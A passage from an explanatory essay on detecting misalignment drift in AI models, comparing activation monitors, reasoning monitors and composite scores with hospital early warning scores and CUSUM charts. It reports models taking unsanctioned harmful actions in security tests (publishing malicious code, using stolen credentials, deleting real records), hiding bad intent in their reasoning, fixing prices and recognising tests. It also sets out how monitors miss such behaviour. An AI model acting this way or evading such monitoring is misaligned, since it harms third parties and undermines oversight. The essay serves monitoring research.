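For each trait they wrote five system prompts that embody it and five that contradict it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. This gave 150 sets of activations on each side. The trait's direction $d_t$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of one:

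$$d_t = \frac{\bar h^{+}_t - \bar h^{-}_t}{\lVert \bar h^{+}_t - \bar h^{-}_t \rVert}$$

They then saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning. At checkpoint $k$ they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts and calculated how far the average had moved along each direction since the start:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\right) \cdot d_t$$

A statistical model turns the seven movements into an estimate of how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers, and the monitor flags any estimate above 6%. Nghiem and colleagues tested it on 468 checkpoints of four small open models, using training data that was not used to build the monitor. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. A monitor based on a single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64.

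The monitor detected misalignment very well but gave little advance notice. In 24 training runs that turned dangerous, it fired before the model's answers crossed the 6% threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. This is roughly what one would expect, because the statistical model had learned to estimate how misaligned a checkpoint already was, not to forecast the next one. But all five false alarms came from runs that later turned dangerous, so a monitor built to forecast might do better. For now the main benefit is lower testing costs, since a developer can read activations at every checkpoint and run the expensive behavioral tests only on those the monitor flags.

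*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) found a similar gap for a simpler failure, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. Detectors trained on the activations of two models, Apertus and Llama, gave warning before most of these loops. On a third model, Mistral, they caught 99% of the failures, but the median first alarm came after the loop had started.

Activation monitors also need a suitable baseline. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their monitor to a larger Qwen model without recalibrating it, the main version missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibration cut the miss rate to 16.4%, but it did not solve the problem for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. Hospital staff have the same difficulty with a patient who arrives sick, because they have not recorded what is normal for that person.

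### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a second model can read that reasoning for signs of bad intent. In the cheating model that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied, 40% to 80% of the misaligned responses consisted of misaligned reasoning followed by a harmless-looking answer, so a monitor that read only the answers would have missed them.

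Training can easily spoil a model's reasoning as a warning signal. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized a model during training whenever a monitor detected bad intent in its reasoning. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving.

Reasoning can also mislead a monitor when nobody has trained the model to hide anything. In the most serious of the Claude incidents, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. One of Anthropic's monitors treated this claim as true and flagged about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results. In another incident, however, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not written about it. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have covered both cases.

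### Known doses of harmful training

Kaplan used both probes and internal readings on the same models in an experiment with harmful medical advice, so the two methods can be compared directly. The models were Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each on the same 6,000 medical questions and varied the share with subtly harmful answers. For Qwen, Kaplan tested eleven shares from 0% to 100%, and for Llama, 0%, 75%, 90% and 100%.

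The 0% copy, trained only on correct advice, served as the baseline. It was a better baseline than the original model because fine-tuning on harmless data also changes behavior. Llama's 0% copy refused harmful requests 19 percentage points less often than the original did.

Kaplan wrote a separate set of test prompts for each trait. One has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model turns down access or resources that its task does not need. Another has 30 about whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six wordings. A third set has 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A different AI model labeled every answer as aligned or not. Keeping the sets separate mattered because a single overall score had missed the drift in a preliminary run.

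Kaplan also ran a null test in which every copy answered every probe twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers had to be noise. On self-interest, the sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 comparisons, which is the number expected by chance at the 5% level. The smallest drift the full design could reliably detect was about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on, and about 6.5 to 11 points in Llama or in Qwen with reasoning off.

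The table shows the main results by dose. The self-interest columns give the percentage-point change in aligned answers relative to the 0% copy. The medical columns give the share of harmful answers to questions outside the training data. The last column gives Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking as a percentage of its shift at the full dose.

| Dose | Self-interest: Qwen with reasoning | Self-interest: Qwen without reasoning | Self-interest: Llama | Medical: Qwen with reasoning | Medical: Qwen without reasoning | Internal reading: Qwen |
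|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% | 100% |

The figures for the 75% dose show how much drift Qwen's reasoning could hide. With reasoning, the self-interest answers were barely different from the 0% copy's. Without it, the same weights did 30 points worse, and the internal reading had moved 71% of the way. (The drop of 4.7 points at the 25% dose is small enough to be chance.)

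A little reasoning hid most of the change. At the 75% dose, Kaplan measured a drift of 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens (a few sentences) of reasoning. In a separate run, meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of the drift, cutting it from 23 points to 15, though this result is less certain.

Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2% of replies at every dose Kaplan checked, so Qwen was apparently not concealing bad intentions, and a monitor reading its reasoning would have found little. Kaplan offers two main explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mostly how Qwen answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also allow the model's original safety training to take effect again. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation, but Kaplan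 has not done this.

A serious weakness of the internal readings is that they can also change after harmless training. Qwen's power-seeking reading shifted even when all the training advice was correct, and harmful answers caused an additional shift only about half as large. Yet the copy trained on correct advice did not give worse self-interest answers. Like a fast breathing rate, the reading is sensitive but not specific. If it jumped after a routine update, a developer would need to fine-tune a matched copy on harmless data to tell whether the update was harmful.

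### How far this resembles compensation

Qwen resembles a bleeding patient in one respect: the measure most people would check stays normal while the underlying state gets worse, and then becomes abnormal. Switching off Qwen's reasoning is a little like giving the patient an anesthetic, which can relax the blood vessels and cause an immediate drop in the blood pressure that the body had been keeping up.

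But the body compensates in response to an injury, and this changes the pulse and breathing. Qwen reasoned whether or not its training had been harmful, and reasoning improved every copy. Even in the copy trained on correct advice, the share of aligned self-interest answers rose from 84% without reasoning to 97% with a long token allowance. The harmful copies also did not clearly reason more. The 0% copy used up its token allowance before answering at least once on 30% of the probes, and the 100% copy did so on 40%, a difference too small to tell them apart.

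One of Kaplan's side experiments looks more like compensation, because the model's behavior held steady while its effort rose. Before each probe, Kaplan gave a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned 100 medical exchanges, written as if the model had already answered them. When all 100 answers were harmful, the model's self-interest answers hardly changed and it gave no harmful medical advice. But it often reasoned until it ran out of tokens, leaving 55 of 790 probes and 46 of 240 medical questions unanswered. When the examples were correct, it answered all the probes and questions. The experiment does not establish that the model's behavior would eventually have changed. But operators can count unanswered questions without a judge, and it would be worth testing whether that count rises before behavior changes.

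Kaplan's results also don't show how much lead time the signals give, because the copies of Qwen were separate models, each trained to a fixed dose, whereas a bleeding patient passes through each stage in turn. The close match between internal readings and reasoning-off answers is less impressive than it looks, because Kaplan also took the internal readings with reasoning off. The two models are small, and most doses had only one training run.

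Still, the experiment suggests a simple stress test for operators who can switch a model's reasoning off, which is to compare its answers with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the share of aligned self-interest answers by about 9 percentage points for the 0% copy and about 38 for the 75% copy. An operator who recorded this gap at release could treat a much wider one later as a warning, even if the answers with reasoning on had not changed.

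### Models that recognize a test

Patients may breathe differently when they notice a nurse counting their breaths, but patients with internal bleeding cannot keep their blood pressure normal just for the ward round. A language model, however, might behave well on questions that look like tests and differently with real users. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

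Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They showed a model each transcript, asked it up to five questions about where the exchange came from, and used the share of "test" verdicts as the transcript's score. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three closed model families scored highest in its family. If that trend continues, each new model will recognize a fixed set of probes more easily.

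A model that can recognize a test when asked does not necessarily act on that knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found that how well a model detects a test, how much it changes its behavior as a result, and how controllable it is in this respect can differ widely. Kaplan's results are also somewhat reassuring. Two AI judges rated the probes 6 out of 7 for looking like tests, but the self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. Qwen's drift was a side effect of training, though, so the finding may not apply to a model that hides its drift on purpose.

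Evaluators of the most capable models are less confident. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no spontaneous sabotage of safety research by two later Claude models, but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

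Tests can understate or overstate misbehavior. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may behave worse than it would in real use, because it expects no consequences. Kaplan recommends internal readings along with probes drawn unpredictably from real conversations, which would be harder for the model to recognize. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that the activations of all six models it studied also distinguished tests from real use, which is some reason for caution about internal readings.

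### Failures with little or no slow phase

Anthropic's security-test incidents are a hard case for early warning. Four Claude models gained access to real systems during exercises that asked them to break into a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), then added a fourth and a much longer analysis in September.

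In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no evidence that the models tried to hide their actions or had any goal beyond the exercise.

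Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of anything this severe. They had never included a security exercise with mixed evidence about whether it was real and no permitted solution. Looking back, the company identified several milder signs:

- **Earlier conduct.** Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs, and Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation.
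- **Training records.** On certain computer tasks, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by calling the setting simulated in 0.65% of episodes early in training and 0.14% late in training. Three earlier models were below 0.1% late in training.
- **A choice between two versions.** Anthropic trained Mythos 5 with and without a set of exercises that reward a model for accepting failure. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between runs, and staff found it more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls the decision a mistake.

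Probably none of these would have worked as an alarm. The training figure was falling, so a monitor looking for deterioration would have recorded an improvement. Claude Opus 5 had a late figure of 0.21%, higher than Mythos 5's, yet behaved much better in later tests. Small amounts of misconduct are also common. UK AISI found attempts to cheat in its security tests by every model it included. A sign that every model shows can't identify the dangerous one, just as an abnormal pulse means little if most patients on the ward have one.

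Later tests do not settle how much has improved, either. In Anthropic's recreation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the setting was simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 test runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize the test.

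Although the misbehavior began abruptly, there was plenty of time within the run to stop it before it caused harm. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and decided, between its 60th and 69th, to publish the package. It then spent more than 1,300 actions getting the necessary accounts before it succeeded. A monitor that checked each action could have stopped the run during that time, and Anthropic says its newer blocking monitors reliably catch this behavior.

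The model's own answers would have been an unreliable warning during that time. Anthropic replayed the run, paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the decision to publish, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. The share had fallen to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero when the package was published.

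The interval can also be much shorter. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. A deletion takes one action, so reviewing the transcript the next day would have been too late. Only a check before the action ran could have prevented the deletion.

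## Combining signals into one score

When harm builds up gradually, several mild signs may appear before any one looks alarming. NEWS2 therefore gives each measurement points for its distance from normal and adds up the points. The table gives the rules from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) and applies them to one patient.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Patient | Points |
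|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less | 94 | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | – | Oxygen | – | Air | 0 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more | 105 | 1 |
| Pulse (per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more | 95 | 1 |
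| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, or not fully awake | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.2 | 1 |

The total is 6, enough for an urgent review, although no single reading is extreme. The pulse and blood pressure are well within the usual limits for calling a rapid response team, and the breathing rate is below the cutoff of 27 that Fieselmann and colleagues tested. A hospital that judged each sign separately would probably not call anyone.

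Two features of the table matter for AI models too. Readings that are too low and readings that are too high both add points, so one abnormality can never cancel another. The table also makes almost no adjustment for what is normal for a particular person. The main exception is a second oxygen scale for patients who have a target saturation of 88–92% because they retain carbon dioxide, usually as a result of chronic lung disease. On that scale, this patient's 94% on room air would add no points, and the total would be 5.

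### Why one extreme reading is enough

A total can also hide a serious problem. A patient who suddenly becomes confused while every other sign stays normal scores only 3, which is in the low-risk range. The doctors and nurses who designed NEWS worried about such cases, according to the Royal College of Physicians, so they made a score of 3 on any one measurement, called a red score, a trigger by itself. They expected this trigger to be needed only rarely, because an illness that badly disturbs one sign usually disturbs others. A fever, for example, normally comes with a faster pulse or faster breathing.

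The 2012 version treated a red score, which is a 3 on a single sign, the same as a total of 5. This rule came from clinical consensus. Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues tested it on 942,887 sets of observations from Portsmouth in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores* (2015). Patients with a total of 5 were about four times as likely to die, have a cardiac arrest or need unplanned intensive care within 24 hours as patients whose total of 3 came from a single sign.

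Calling a doctor only for totals of 5 or more would have produced 220 calls a day and given warning of 2.99 serious events, or about 74 calls per event. Adding the red-score rule would have raised this to 307 calls and 3.08 events, which is nearly a thousand extra calls for each additional event.

These figures may understate how useful the red scores were. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and Jarvis and colleagues point out that one very abnormal reading might worry them more than several mild ones. If staff treated those patients sooner, the patients would have done better and their red scores would have looked less dangerous. The study also covered only one hospital trust.

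Jarvis and colleagues suggested keeping a single-sign trigger but setting it at more extreme values. In 2017, the College kept the existing values and ranked a red score on a single sign below a total score of 5. Its chart, *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), classes a red score as "low–medium" risk but still specifies an urgent review on the ward.

### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually summarize a score's accuracy as its AUROC, the measure that Li and colleagues used for test recognition. For an early warning score, it is the chance that a random deteriorating case outscores a random stable one, with ties counting as half:

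$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{det}} > S_{\text{stable}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{det}} = S_{\text{stable}})$$

Suppose three patients who deteriorate score 7, 5 and 2, and four stable patients score 5, 2, 1 and 0. There are 12 ways to pair a deteriorating patient with a stable one. The deteriorating patient scores higher in nine pairs and ties in two. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Because every pair has one deteriorating patient and one stable one, the AUROC doesn't reflect how rare deterioration is. When it is rare, most alerts from a score with an AUROC of 0.83 can still be false.

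Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2013), in *The ability of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to discriminate patients*, applied NEWS and 33 other scores to 198,755 sets of observations from one hospital's medical admissions unit. For predicting death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care within 24 hours, NEWS had an AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.834 for the next-best score. To catch about three-quarters of the observations that came before such an event, staff would have had to respond to 17% of all values with NEWS and 22% with the next-best score.

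NEWS reached 0.894 for death and 0.857 for unplanned intensive care admission, but only 0.722 for cardiac arrest, where it was not clearly better than the best alternative score. Smith and colleagues suggest that some arrests happen without any earlier disturbance, and Gonem and colleagues later found this in Nottingham.

The figure for death is probably too favorable. NEWS is a lightly modified version of an earlier score, whose developers had adjusted its cutoffs to predict death within 24 hours in the same records. The figure for intensive care is more convincing because nobody had tuned the score to predict that event. It is also more useful, since a warning helps most when treatment can still change the outcome.

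Studies of hospital early warning scores often use weak methods. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 95 studies that developed or tested such scores and rated every one at high risk of bias. Many studies discarded incomplete records. A quarter of those that tested a score on new data included fewer than 35 patients who had the outcome being predicted, although the usual advice is at least 100. Fewer than a fifth checked calibration, or whether predicted risks match observed rates.

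Most of the tests on new data also used only one set of observations per patient, usually the first. These tests can show that patients who arrive sicker do worse, but they provide little evidence about whether the score would catch someone who worsens on the third day. Testing an AI model only at release has the same limitation.

Gerry and colleagues also criticize adding points. Adding them assumes that 2 points for breathing mean the same as 2 points for pulse, and a total of 6 does not correspond to a specific risk of death. Computers can calculate better weights, so hospitals no longer need to keep the arithmetic simple enough for a nurse to do on a paper chart.

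### Whether machine learning helps

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared three simple points scores with three commercial ones that it classes as AI. It used records of 362,926 stays at seven US hospitals and counted a ward death or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours as deterioration. The table gives each score's positive predictive value at a moderate threshold, where most scores caught about half the observations that preceded a deterioration. Lead time is the median at a stricter threshold and counts as zero when a score never reached that threshold.

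| Score | Type | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 17.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 8.7% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 9.5% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 6.9% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 6.3% | 1 hour |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Points | 0.757 | 8.2% | 5 hours |

Machine learning can help. At the moderate threshold, eCART would have flagged 41,540 fewer hospital stays than NEWS while missing only 66 more deteriorations. But the other two AI scores did no better than NEWS, which a nurse can work out by hand. The study lists AgileMD, which sells eCART, as an affiliation, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

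The Rothman Index and NEWS have almost the same AUROC, yet the Rothman Index gave more false alerts and much less warning. This can happen because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while a hospital uses only one or two. The AUROC of NEWS also varied across the seven hospitals, from 0.784 to 0.870, which is a wider gap than the overall one between NEWS and eCART. A company that adopts someone else's score for its AI models should expect to test it again on its own systems.

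All these figures concern the next 24 hours. Plummer, Cong and colleagues (2025) say in *Improving the Predictive Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score 2* that accuracy is limited over longer periods, and they plan to add information such as age and recent trends.

### The case for single warning signs

Some hospitals don't combine warning signs into a total score. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) describes a US federal hospital where any one of 14 signs brings an intensive care nurse and doctor to the bedside within ten minutes. The signs include labored breathing and general concern about the patient, neither of which NEWS measures.

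Researchers examined 182 calls to hospital response teams and estimated what each patient's NEWS score would have been. Only 10 patients would have reached 7 points, the level for calling the team, and 158 would have scored 4 or less. Yet 122 of the 182 moved to a higher level of care. Of the 58 who went to intensive care, 46 would have been in the low-risk range.

The comparison is much less favorable to single signs than it looks. It includes only patients whom single signs had flagged, so it leaves out anyone NEWS would have caught and single signs missed. The scoring method also made a low total almost inevitable. Gazmuri and colleagues describe giving points only for the signs that had prompted the call, and three-quarters of the calls involved just one sign. One sign is worth at most 3 points, or 5 if the patient is also on oxygen, so those patients could not have reached 7 however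 abnormal their other readings were.

Gazmuri and colleagues also credit their system with a low rate of cardiac arrest, 0.8 per 1,000 admissions. That rate is based on only three arrests, and it is low compared with other hospitals, whose patients may have been sicker. The study more reliably shows that a score cannot respond to signs it does not measure, since general concern was the second most common reason for a call. The College likewise says that a clinician's concern should override the score.

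Other comparisons are less one-sided. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* studied 1,586 emergency patients. The single-sign system was more strongly associated with death and a NEWS2 total above 4 with intensive care, but both predicted poorly when used as simple triggers. *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning scores* (2015) tested a version of NEWS that gives one point for each abnormal sign. Of the scores compared, only the full NEWS did better. Much of the benefit of a total therefore seems to come from noticing several abnormal signs at once, and less from the exact weights.

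### Drift in one dimension or in many

A total score works on hospital wards because illness tends to disturb several vital signs together. It is less clear that drift in an AI model affects several indicators together. Before the main experiment on harmful medical advice, Kaplan ran a broader set of 282 probes on Qwen, covering seven dimensions of behavior, including sycophancy, honesty about errors and resistance to instructions hidden in a tool's output.

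Training on entirely harmful advice lowered the overall share of aligned answers by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4. That figure alone would not have revealed that the self-interest answers became about 18 points worse and acceptance of oversight fell by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline.

When Kaplan wrote new questions and measured self-interest again, the drop was 12 points. The largest of several noisy results usually shrinks somewhat when remeasured. A company that investigates whichever dimension looks worst should therefore repeat the measurement with new questions before deciding how bad the problem is.

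Qwen's internal readings behaved more like vital signs. When half the training advice was harmful, the reading for honesty had moved 42% of the way to its full-dose value and the reading for corrigibility 37%, not far behind power-seeking. The other traits also shifted with the dose. This may partly explain why Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, which combines seven traits, raised far fewer false alarms than one that followed a single trait. A combined score may suit internal readings better than it suits answers.

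### An example with seven dimensions

Suppose a team measures seven dimensions of a model's conduct before and after an update. It divides each change by its standard error, the typical size of a change due to chance alone, and calls the results $z_1$ to $z_7$. If the noise in each dimension is independent, the average has a standard error only $1/\sqrt{7}$ as large as that of one dimension. Measured in its own standard errors, the average therefore changes by

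$$Z = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_7}{\sqrt{7}}$$

The usual threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 1.96. A team that tests each of the seven dimensions separately has seven chances of a false alarm, so it has to divide the 5% among them and raise the threshold to 2.69. The table compares the two methods.

| True drift | Expected $Z$ of the average (threshold 1.96) | Largest expected single change (threshold 2.69) | Chance the average catches it | Chance the single tests catch it |
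|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension by 4 standard errors | 1.51 | 4 | 33% | 91% |
| All seven by 1 standard error | 2.65 | 1 | 75% | 28% |

Averaging dilutes a large change in one dimension with noise from the other six. It helps when every dimension moves slightly, because the small changes add up faster than the noise.

Kaplan's preliminary run resembles the top row. Judging by the published intervals, self-interest fell by about three standard errors and the overall score by about one. The single-dimension test would have detected the change even with the stricter threshold.

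A team can run both tests. If it allows each a 2.5% false-alarm rate, the thresholds become 2.24 for the average and 2.91 for single dimensions. Together, the tests catch the concentrated drift at least 86% of the time and the broad drift at least about 66% of the time. For each kind of drift, this is slightly worse than using the better test alone but far better than using the other one alone. The team also doesn't have to guess which kind of drift it will face.

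The average loses much of its advantage if the dimensions share noise. With a correlation of 0.3 between dimensions, a shift of one standard error in all seven moves the average by only 1.58 of its own standard errors, which is below the threshold. Shared noise is quite likely in practice, because Kaplan found that an unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers. A difference like that could affect several dimensions at once and look like broad drift. Running both versions on the same server removes this source of error.

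### A proposed index for AI agents

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a composite score for groups of AI agents that work together. The Agent Stability Index combines 12 measures in four categories, each measure scaled so that 1 means perfect stability and 0 means none:

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,R + 0.25\,T + 0.25\,C + 0.20\,B$$

$R$ is the consistency of responses, $T$ the pattern of tool use, $C$ the coordination between agents, and $B$ behavioral boundaries, which covers answer length, new kinds of error and how often a human has to step in. Each is the average of three measures. An agent's first 20 interactions are its baseline. The system calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

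The index has the same weakness as Kaplan's overall score. Suppose all 12 measures start at 1 and the agents' choice of tools then changes completely, taking that measure to 0. The index falls by a third of 0.25, to about 0.92, and no alarm sounds. Even if all three tool measures fell to 0, the index would be exactly 0.75, still not below the threshold. Rath calls human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", but its weight is less than 0.07, the joint lowest of the 12.

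Several of the measures also respond to any kind of change. Shorter answers or a better order of tool calls would lower the index just as misbehavior would, so a low value shows only that something has changed.

All of Rath's results come from simulation. Across 847 workflows, detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and stable systems had a success rate of 87.3%, compared with 50.6% for those that had drifted. These numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often real agents drift. The index is best read as a list of things that might be worth measuring.

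### What a score for AI models would need

A monitoring team should calculate a total score, to catch many small changes, and also set a separate trigger for each dimension. The hospital evidence and the arithmetic both support this design, which NEWS2 already follows in outline. The single triggers need stricter thresholds, because a loose one adds a lot of work for few extra detections, as the red-score rule did in Portsmouth.

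The total should add up harmful changes without letting improvements offset them. If a model becomes more honest about its errors but also more willing to seek access it does not need, a plain average may stay flat. For some traits, a change in either direction is a problem. A model that refuses more requests, for example, may be refusing harmless ones. Giving points for distance from the baseline, as NEWS2 does, would handle both cases. An alert should also list the dimensions that contributed most, so the reviewer knows which answers to read.

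Some events should trigger a review regardless of the score. A single confirmed attempt to disable monitoring warrants one even if every average is normal, much as new confusion in a hospital patient does. A serious concern from a tester or user should also trigger one, since the score may not measure what that person noticed.

The weights are harder to choose because no published study appears to have validated a hospital-style score on deployed language models. Such a study would record the score routinely across many deployments, log harmful incidents, and check whether scores were higher before incidents than at other times. The usual advice is to include at least 100 events in a validation study, so researchers could not rely on rare disasters such as the Claude break-ins. They would probably have to use more common failures, such as actions taken without permission, and agree on how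 to count them. A score that predicts minor failures might not predict serious ones.

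## Telling slow drift from ordinary variation

Any score goes up and down even when nothing has changed, which is why Anthropic at first had trouble telling complaints about Claude Code from normal variation in feedback. Suppose a team scores a model's conduct once a day, and the readings vary by chance around a stable average. A reading at least two standard deviations worse than average will turn up by chance about eight times a year, so it is weak evidence of a change. A week of readings that average one standard deviation worse is much stronger evidence, because if the days are independent, chance produces a week that bad about once in 250 weeks.

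### Trends in vital signs

Few studies have measured how much a patient's vital sign trends help predict deterioration. In *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration*, Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues (2019) screened 7,366 references and found only two eligible studies of vital signs that staff take at intervals.

In the larger study, Churpek and colleagues used 269,999 admissions to five Illinois hospitals to predict deterioration from the current value of each vital sign, then added a measure of its recent history. Adding the slope of the last six readings raised the AUROC by 0.013 on average, while adding the change since the previous reading lowered it by 0.002. For breathing rate, the best single predictor, the AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73 when they added the highest earlier reading.

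Simple statistics explains why the latest change is such a poor guide. Suppose a vital sign worsens steadily by $b$ per reading, and each reading has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two readings contains the noise of both, so the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma} \approx 0.7\,\frac{b}{\sigma} \quad \text{for the latest change, and} \quad \frac{\sqrt{17.5}\;b}{\sigma} \approx 4.2\,\frac{b}{\sigma} \quad \text{for the slope of six readings.}$$

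The slope is about six times as clear. Even so, a gain of 0.013 is small, probably because a patient who has been getting worse usually has a bad current reading too. Brekke and colleagues describe another study, of 1,165 medical patients. Of those whose risk score had risen by the day after admission, 10% died in hospital, compared with 1.1% of the others. The association is strong, but it doesn't show how much the rise tells a doctor who already knows today's score.

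The second eligible study compared patients' first five days in hospital with their last five. Breathing scores rose in patients who died and fell in survivors, but the differences were not statistically significant. A dying patient's last days also include the final collapse, so this comparison could not show that the trend gives advance warning.

In *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality*, a study of 11,331 ward patients, rising scores over the first three days were associated with death, though some patients had flat or falling scores before a serious event. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* describes three studies in which adding trend data to NEWS2 improved prediction. The simplest addition was the patient's highest score in the previous 24 hours, which moderately improved prediction of death. Trends therefore seem worth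 using alongside the current level, and keeping track of the worst recent reading is a simple way to start.

### The cumulative sum chart

Factories have a similar problem when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment. One standard solution is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they amount to strong evidence. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the baseline average from the day's reading and divide by the baseline standard deviation. Call the result $x(t)$, with positive values meaning worse conduct.
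2. Subtract a small allowance, $k$.
3. Add the result to the running total, and reset the total to zero if it falls below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a limit, $h$.

In one line,

$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - k\bigr)$$

The usual settings are $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. When nothing has changed, the average reading is zero and the allowance lowers the total by 0.5 a day, so chance deviations rarely accumulate. If conduct worsens by one standard deviation, the total rises by 0.5 a day on average and reaches 5 after about ten days. University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommends setting $k$ to half the shift the team wants to detect.

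An online textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives an example with 15 simulated readings whose true average rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. The table shows the readings around the change.

| Reading | $x(t)$ | $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 (first after the change) | 1.95 | 1.59 |
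| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

The fourth of the 15 readings was the highest, and it came before anything had changed. No reading reached three standard deviations, so a chart with that limit would never have raised an alarm. The CUSUM raised its alarm on the fifth reading after the change.

Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. The table below gives the textbook's figures for the two charts. Its CUSUM column agrees with the tables that the software company SAS publishes.

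| True shift (standard deviations) | CUSUM | Alarm at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
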